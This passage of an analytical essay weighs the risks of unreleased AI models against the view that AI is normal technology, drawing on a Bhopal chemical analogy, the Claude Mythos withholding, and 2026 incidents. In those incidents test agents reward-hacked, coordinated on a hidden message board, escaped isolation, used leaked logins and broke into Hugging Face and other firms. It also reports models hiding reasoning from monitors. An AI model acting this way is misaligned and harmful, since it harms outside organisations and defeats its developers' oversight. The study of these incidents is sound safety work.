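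The guide also separates the economic case, that AI will spread slowly, from the safety case, that people can control AI even if its own values are unreliable. It treats these as largely independent arguments and says a reader might believe only one of them. Slow adoption by hospitals has little bearing on what a model does inside the organization that developed it, so reassurance about unreleased models has to come almost entirely from the safety case.

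### The developer as first adopter

An AI company can adopt its own model on the day it finishes training, or earlier. Most of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital are weak or missing there. The company does not need to turn the model into a product, persuade a buyer or wait for a licence. Its first users include the people who built it, and the work is mostly programming, the kind of work AI has taken over fastest.

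The company also has reasons to grant wide access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that customers usually have limited access to a model, while its developer can connect it to confidential data and to the systems that train its successors. The paper reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. A company that falls behind in automating research may lose to one that takes more risks.

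*AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company may find its model's flaws only through failures. By then, its staff may already depend on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to learn from failures, but that is much less reassuring when the first user has the broadest access and nobody outside the company can observe the failures.

Some AI researchers expect this kind of use to become more secretive. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting. Twenty answers are too few to show much more than that insiders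 take the idea seriously.

One reply is that learning to use a model well takes much longer than getting access to it, even for its maker. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms that use ChatGPT, cites earlier research in which organisations kept discovering uses for digital tools long after acquiring them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the programmers believed they were 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. A company that overrates its own model is likely to trust it with too much.

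A better reply is that a model can affect outsiders only through connections that its developer has provided or failed to close, even if the developer adopts it at once and gives it excellent research tools. Faster research does not by itself give the model access to a bank's computers or build a weapon. If the developer controls those connections, how quickly it adopts the model matters much less.

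This reply is right about where the danger lies, but it makes safety depend on the developer's discipline. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the guardrails that the company uses in production would have detected what its models were doing. This supports the claim that known controls can work, but it also shows that a developer may not have them switched on. Commercial pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two employees raised concerns about monitoring, and that executives responded by insisting that tests go ahead quickly so that models could come out on time.

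The guide's claim that risks arise when AI is "deployed" is false if deployment means sale to the public, because a model with no customers has already done damage elsewhere. The claim is much easier to defend if deployment means running a model with access to something that matters, which includes tests and internal work as well as products. Narayanan and Kapoor can then agree with METR that an unreleased model may endanger the public, though the two sides would still disagree about how difficult that danger is to prevent.

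### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor state in their guide that a breakthrough in capabilities should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to it. Evidence about access and control would be more relevant. If models repeatedly harmed outsiders although their developers had restricted and monitored them competently, that would be strong evidence against the claim that control is not especially hard. The claim would also be weaker if companies routinely turned controls off because the controls slowed research, even if they worked perfectly when on.

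Their expectation of slow change would look wrong if AI agents began to produce research that expert reviewers accepted, and the companies using them then gained power outside the laboratory just as quickly. Better models alone would fit the theory, and so would a long delay before they affected the world. Rapid, largely unsupervised use in hospitals or power grids soon after a jump in capabilities would also count against it.

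The view that unreleased models are a major danger in their own right would be less plausible if companies used very capable models internally for years, with broad access, and outside investigators found few serious incidents. It would also be less plausible if nearly all the harm came from customers misusing public models, or if ordinary measures such as network isolation kept stopping escape attempts by internal models.

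Both sides can explain away much of today's evidence. Believers in rapid change argue that current productivity figures are a poor guide to future systems that could remove their own obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the camps disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now, and that each grows more certain as data arrive. Internal use is even harder to judge because, as one interviewed researcher said of internal-only models, "there's just less information". An absence of reported problems is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone independent can check the record.

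## The view that a dangerous model is safest kept inside

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. METR had treated a company's possession of such a model as the danger, but Anthropic withheld the model as a precaution. Some abilities do most of their damage when outsiders can use them, so on this view a developer that finds such an ability in a model should not sell access to the public until it has filters that work.

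The one well-known precedent was OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019. *Claude Mythos*, a post by the blogger thezvi, calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a company at first kept from the public altogether. GPT-2 fits only loosely, because OpenAI published a small version at once and the full one nine months later. Anthropic also had a specific worry and a long list of examples, whereas OpenAI was worried more generally about what fluent machine-written text might do.

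### What Mythos Preview could do

The examples were zero-days, which are flaws in software that its makers don't yet know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of them within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model chained several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

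The maintainers fixed those three before Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets a company prove later that it knew something without revealing it now.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that accompanied the model, gives these hacking skills as the main reason for holding it back. A footnote adds that the company's safety policy did not require this. Anthropic apparently could have sold the model to everyone under its own rules, so the precaution depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

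### Who received it, and for how long

Anthropic did not sell the model to the public, but it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms of the scheme, called Project Glasswing, restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated.

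Defenders were meant to gain a head start by finding and fixing the worst flaws first, so that a later attacker with a similar model would find less to exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company also admitted that people could not verify flaws, tell the maintainers and get fixes out as fast as new flaws were being found. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations were joining.

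Anthropic never said how long withholding the model would work, but it didn't expect it to work for long. In its April announcement, the company warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and that defending the world's software might take years while AI would advance substantially within months. It eventually wanted to sell models of this class widely, once it had filters for their most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those filters first on a weaker model.

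By June, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, which the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* describes as a public version of the new Claude Mythos 5 with extra precautions. Mythos 5 itself went to selected partners. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access, which gives qualified security professionals its best models with fewer filters.

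Strict withholding lasted about two months, and its replacement looks more like licensing. Two months is a useful head start for fixing known flaws, but it is short compared with the years Anthropic thought the whole job might take. The figure of 10,000 flaws counts those found, whether or not they have been fixed.

### Glasswing and the trade in MIC

Union Carbide's sales of MIC to other pesticide makers were also a kind of limited release. Like an AI company that releases a model only to selected customers, Union Carbide could truthfully tell the public that it did not sell the product to them.

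The biggest difference is that Union Carbide shipped MIC itself, while Glasswing partners send questions to the model and get answers back without ever holding the weights. A drum of MIC was as poisonous at a customer's plant as at Institute, and every customer who stored it put more neighbours at risk. Anthropic can monitor partners' traffic and cut them off, but Union Carbide had no such control over a drum it had delivered. The separation isn't perfect, since partners could also reach the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so more firms have to help guard it.

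The model's answers do leave, and some are dangerous by themselves. An attacker who has a working method for taking over a Linux machine can use it without the model. The method stays dangerous until the fix reaches the machines that need it, much as MIC stayed dangerous until it became carbaryl. The 10,000 flaws from May are a sort of inventory, which built up for the same reason MIC did at Institute, because one stage of the work ran faster than the next. The comparison is imperfect, since the flaws existed before anyone looked for them, and leaving them unfound would have left them for attackers. But a list of unfixed flaws is a better target for a thief than the same flaws sitting unnoticed in old code.

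The Next Web reported the known case of unauthorised access, which occurred among data-labelling contractors. It involved people who already had a legitimate way into Anthropic's systems, not a leak of that list. Every approved organisation adds more people with legitimate access, and after June there were roughly 200 such organisations.

### What Anthropic concludes about its own use

Anthropic's staff had the model long before the partners did. Early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. It had not held such a review for any earlier model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it.

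Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use of the model in research, model training, security and the building of safeguards, some of it with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was worried about, and the company writes that limits on the model's access were not enough to rule out any of them. The six actions were doing safety research badly on purpose across the board, undermining particular safety projects, planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, copying itself to outside machines, and running inside the company without permission. The update leaves out harm through outside customers because there were so few of them.

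Any of the six can cause harm only if the model attempts it and succeeds. Anthropic assesses these two conditions separately. It had seen no sign that the model had consistent hidden goals, although the model sometimes broke rules to finish a difficult task and earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they had done. It relied on monitoring and security to stop any attempt from succeeding. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

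As one reason for that rating, Anthropic argues that if its earlier models had been pursuing bad goals, warning signs would have appeared once they were in heavy use, and none did. It infers that Mythos, which came from a similar process, is probably similar, though it gives this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger. But part of the evidence comes from what people saw after release. Models that are never released would provide much less of it, so the argument weakens as a company withholds more of them.

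Anthropic is fairly frank about the other limits. Many of the objective tests had become too easy to measure Mythos's abilities, so the company relied on staff opinion and noisy trends. Late in testing, it found that it might be underestimating the model's abilities and trusting the model's written reasoning too much. In its risk update, Anthropic admits errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says its standard of rigour is good enough for this model but not for more capable ones.

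By August, when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, its staff were also making heavy use of the unreleased Model 2. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays a score of 62.8% for Model 2, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. That reason has nothing to do with danger, so Model 2 should not count as a second case like Mythos. It shows that a company may keep its strongest model inside as a matter of routine.

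The August report breaks the danger into three kinds of misalignment: the kind Anthropic knows about, an unknown kind that would show up across many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in special circumstances. In symbols, the total is

risk = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

where, for each kind i, p is the chance that it exists, h the harm to expect if it does, and u the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic fills in the terms with words such as "unlikely", not with numbers. thezvi objects that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to calculate with it. That's fair, though it does at least make clear where the company is guessing.

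Two claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) matter most for withholding. The first is that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company considers more manageable is less likely to come from customers' use than from its own. If that is right, withholding a model from customers removes only the smaller part of this danger. The second is that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and the company acknowledges that much of its remaining argument depends on this. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers had seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write cover stories for the people monitoring them. Her sources are anonymous, and she doesn't say how often this happened, but her account is evidence against the second claim, which Anthropic's argument depends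 on most.

Outsiders have checked these assessments only in part. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report's judgement of what its best model could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but cut nothing. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published a post questioning whether the April assessment would have caught a badly misaligned model. According to the same post, models at the level of Mythos are unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, so the rating may be right for reasons other than the tests.

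### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI spent years arguing for nearly the opposite policy. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that companies should release a series of steadily stronger systems so that people, institutions and lawmakers could adjust to each before the next. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Users find faults that testers never think of, and the company corrects them while the system is still fairly weak. If a company withholds several generations and then releases one, society has to adjust to all the changes at once.

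The argument works well for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but Mythos is a hard case for it. An attacker can use a new flaw on the day of release, while a hospital may take months to install the fix, so the lessons from the first round of use would have come from break-ins. Giving defenders the model first seems clearly better than giving it to everyone at once. Glasswing is also closer to gradual release than it looks, because Anthropic released Mythos in stages based on who could use it, much as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages based on model size.

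Neither policy does anything about the weeks before the first outsider gets access, when only the staff are using the model.

Critics of secrecy also complain that withholding models widens the gap between what companies have and what everyone else knows. For example, Anthropic's February risk report seems to have come out the same day that staff got access to Mythos, and in the forum comment *joanv's shortform*, joanv asks whether the report should have mentioned it. The most capable model the report discussed was Claude Opus 4.6, so even a careful reader's knowledge of the company's models would have been out of date on the day of publication.

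The gap may have grown since. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future ones internal permanently. Outsiders would then get only the results, perhaps scientific findings or specialised products. They already have one such result, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The public can learn from a proof that a powerful model exists, but very little about how it behaves when it is stuck. That behaviour can be studied without releasing the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

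### What withholding removes and what it leaves

Consumers at Bhopal could not buy methyl isocyanate (MIC), but that did not protect the people who lived beside the plant. Keeping a model from the public likewise protects against some risks but not others.

| Danger | Effect of withholding the model from the public |
|---|---|
| Strangers use it for hacking or weapons | Mostly removed, until someone else sells a similar model |
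| Rivals copy it by collecting its answers | Much reduced, since only partners and staff can ask |
| Hospitals or banks come to rely on a faulty model | Removed, except among partners |
| Staff, contractors or partners misuse it | Still there, among fewer people |
| Thieves take the weights | Still there, and a model nobody can buy may be worth more to steal |
| The model gets out of a test | Still there, because tests come before release |
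| The model sabotages research or code inside the company | Still there |
| The model speeds up the making of stronger ones | Still there, and possibly greater if the company has more computing power to spare |
| One company gains a private advantage over everyone else | Worse |

The first row was the urgent one for Mythos, and Anthropic was probably right to act on it. The rows below it also matter, and they need measures inside the company. Anthropic has acknowledged this publicly, with a spokesperson telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Both developers have at times paused some of their work, and Anthropic has been building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

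The public also never agreed to the remaining risk. Anthropic has compared Mythos to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a novice would because people hire better guides for harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose their mountain, and that the public is more like the passengers on an aircraft. For a withheld model, even that comparison overstates the public's consent, because passengers choose to fly.

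## What happened when unreleased models reached other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. The companies had given the models hacking exercises, and the models had moved on from the practice targets to real ones. Nobody had stolen the models, and no employee had told them to attack these organisations.

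Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that left models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's models broke through isolation that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI's case is more worrying because a mistake in setting up a test is fairly easy to correct, but a model that can get out of a test its developers believed was sealed is a harder problem.

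### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models broke into it during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each use a computer to work on a task alone. Each agent had its own sealed environment, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact with each other or the internet.

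The trouble began two months earlier, during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note on a shared software service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes, and the service became an unofficial message board. The next day an agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face using a stranger's login that had leaked onto the public internet. By 26 May, agents were using leaked logins to create their own pages on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in, but the agents were already using other people's accounts without authorisation.

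OpenAI missed several chances to stop the hacking tests. A team inside the company noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in July did not understand what it meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run using the board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

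By 9 July the agents had a new message board and had got past their isolation and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Once they could run commands on one of its machines, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research network led it to investigate. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced.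 OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in teams. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, played a smaller part. Its agents, which ran with reduced safeguards in the test, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset.

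The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), they reached five customer datasets. Outside Hugging Face, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and stored files in a stranger's account on a platform that OpenAI doesn't name.

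OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected, and Modal confirmed that its underlying platform had not been compromised. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never went into use. However, on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second internal model that regained administrator access that day using material that earlier agents had left behind.

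### Why the agents kept going

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI names reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend, as a main cause of the incident. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

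The agents rarely gave up, which made this worse. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because the weakness an agent had to exploit could not be exploited.

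Agents also adopted one another's goals. One hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and went ahead. Some other agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The refusals suggest that training had given the models some scruples, but a message from another copy of the same model could override them.

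At OpenAI's invitation, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the agents' behaviour and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the July runs never joined the board.

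OpenAI's account stresses agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, and breaking into Hugging Face did nothing for their scores.

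This investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but stood by their conclusions. They did not cover the events in training or OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

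Anthropic has some experimental evidence for the link with training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible. Anthropic reports that, in simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attack outsiders. The model did not go nearly as far before this training, and neither did several of the company's public models. Cheating in training is probably not the only cause, but these results make it hard to treat the July attack as a fluke caused by one badly designed test.

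### The same models with customers' safeguards

OpenAI ran the July tests without the protections it uses for customers. It normally filters dangerous hacking requests, gives its products standing instructions to stay within bounds, and offers a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. It left these out to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also had monitors that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

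After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's technical report also describes experiments with Codex, the company's coding product, in which the rate could fall to less than 1% of the original. The report calls those experiments preliminary.

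Instructions and software around a model do not change its weights, so the hazard was the same in both set-ups, but the risk fell. That is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of the danger depends on how people run a model. It also means that the label "unreleased" matters less than the conditions that usually go with it, since GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and still took part in the attack.

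I would not put too much weight on the exact number, though.

OpenAI ran the experiment itself, after the event, and "could fall" describes a favourable result, not an average. Even after a hundredfold reduction, some agents would still attack when a company runs tens of thousands of them. Applied directly to the 700 attackers, the reduction would leave about seven. The true figure might be lower, because many agents joined after reading what others had posted, or higher, because a few determined agents can make it possible for the rest to attack.

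A developer can't keep every safeguard on while measuring what a model can do without them, so these tests have to rely on isolation and on monitors that don't weaken the model. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

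### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. All three occurred in test environments from Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

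The incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within about an hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.
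- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident to this account. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, a much wider set that included training runs, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although the automated search in July had missed the January incident.

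The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was part of a simulation. By September the company thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

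Further experiments suggest that Mythos 5 could stop but often didn't. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. An explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

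Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case. As with OpenAI, the safeguards applied to customer use would have helped a great deal, but a developer cannot assume that every safeguard will work.

### Meta, and a test with the internet switched on

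Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August and gave few details. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

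Meta didn't name the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) relays a report that it was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July. It is unclear whether the model had been released by the time of the test, so the incident is weak evidence about unreleased models in particular. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

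The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, its normal practice in hacking tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is about one run in five, far above the rate in Anthropic's own review, though the two sets of tests used different models and tasks.

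| Model | On sale when tested? | How it reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | No, and never meant to be | Got past its isolation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, but tested with fewer safeguards | Got past its isolation |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Access left open by mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No, tested before release | Access left open by mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | No, tested before release | Access left open by mistake |
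| Anthropic's internal research model | No | Access left open by mistake |
| Meta's model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Access left open by mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK test | Not to the general public | Access given on purpose |

### How much the cases prove

Unreleased models have harmed outsiders. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion by a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone, and the companies that Claude attacked were not involved in Anthropic's tests. On this point, METR's January 2025 warning was right and the comparison with methyl isocyanate (MIC) is accurate.

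The harm was small, and nowhere near the scale of Bhopal. The documented losses are credentials, private files, some database records, and the time people spent cleaning up. No account mentions a physical injury. But the agents at Hugging Face had enough access to do far more damage. They were after a test score, and that aim limited the harm at least as much as any defence did.

Nearly all the harm also came from exercises in which a developer had told a model to hack something. According to Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Meta's systems had been told to hack but hit real targets instead of test ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with one supplier's test environments rather than four separate model failures. METR (2026) reported that an initial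 scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

These readings fit Meta's case well, Anthropic's only in part, and OpenAI's least. A better-configured environment would have kept Claude offline but would not have changed how Mythos 5 reasoned once it had internet access. In OpenAI's case, ExploitGym asked for attacks on practice software, but some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The sceptics also have trouble explaining the leaked logins in May, because those agents were looking for a missing file, not taking a hacking test.

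None of the cases shows a model with a long-term plan of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI's agents, though they talked of a "collective", were mostly trying to pass an exam. The models pursued their tasks recklessly, but they weren't scheming. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the outside investigators, still called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and added that it "might be the last one we get". Calling it a major warning shot seems fair, but the claim that it might be the last is a guess.

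All the known intrusions ended, but not always because somebody stopped them. Activity at Hugging Face dropped after many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July, a week before OpenAI knew what had happened. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and the January incident stayed hidden until August.

The important question in the dispute between METR and Narayanan and Kapoor is whether competent controls would have been enough, and these cases can't settle it. Anthropic and Meta had no working barrier between their models and the internet. OpenAI had one, and its models got past it, but the company had also left its best monitors off and let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI has since paused some training and tightened its safeguards. A similar break-in under the new safeguards would be much stronger evidence that control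 is hard.

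## How an unreleased model is like a stored chemical and how it is not

The comparison between unreleased AI models and methyl isocyanate (MIC) is an argument from analogy. It infers from the features they share that unreleased models, like MIC, can endanger people who aren't customers. This inference works only if the shared features are the ones that caused the danger. MIC and AI models are both expensive and both come out of a long process, but neither of those features caused the deaths in Bhopal.

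The features that did kill people are fairly easy to list, and an unreleased model has only some of them.

| What made MIC dangerous to the neighbours | Does an unreleased model share it? |
|---|---|
| It was much more poisonous than the insecticide | Sometimes. An early version can behave worse than the finished one |
| A spill turned to gas and drifted over the fence | Only with help from a network connection, a thief or a careless employee |
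| Water in the tank started a reaction that fed on its own heat | Loosely. At Hugging Face, many agents joined the attack after reading other agents' messages |
| The plant kept tens of tons in one place | No. One copy of the weights is enough |
| It stayed in the tank after production stopped | Yes. The weights outlast the training run |
| People lived beside the plant | No. The victims can be on another continent |

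### MIC and carbaryl

Carbaryl is poisonous too, and how much milder it is than MIC depends on how it enters the body. CDC's *Methyl isocyanate* (1994) lists tests in which half the rats died after swallowing 51.5 milligrams of MIC per kilogram of body weight. The National Research Council puts that dose at 307 milligrams per kilogram for carbaryl, so MIC was about six times as poisonous when swallowed.

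The gap is far wider when animals breathe the two substances. Half the rats died after six hours in air with 6.1 parts of MIC per million, or about 0.014 milligrams per litre. Fewer than half died at 3.4 milligrams of carbaryl per litre, over 200 times as much, although the two tests may have differed in length. Human volunteers' eyes watered within five minutes at two parts of MIC per million, and the volunteers found 21 parts unbearable. The limits for American workers differ by a factor of 100. OSHA's *Carbaryl*, a data sheet from the US workplace safety agency, lists a limit of 5 milligrams per cubic metre of air over a working day, and OSHA's *Methyl Isocyanate* lists 0.05.

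Carbaryl is also a solid that hardly evaporates. At 25°C, MIC's vapour pressure is more than ten million times higher. Even if carbaryl had been as poisonous as MIC, it could not have spread across Bhopal as a gas.

The product isn't always milder than the intermediate. Aldicarb, the other main pesticide that the Institute plant made from MIC, is highly toxic whether someone swallows it, breathes it or gets it on their skin. The manufacturer bound it to gypsum granules to reduce dust and protect the people who handled it. So the danger depended on its form as well as its toxicity.

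### Early versions of Claude

Some early versions of AI models have behaved much worse than the finished ones. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, according to the system card Anthropic published in May 2025. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but it still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

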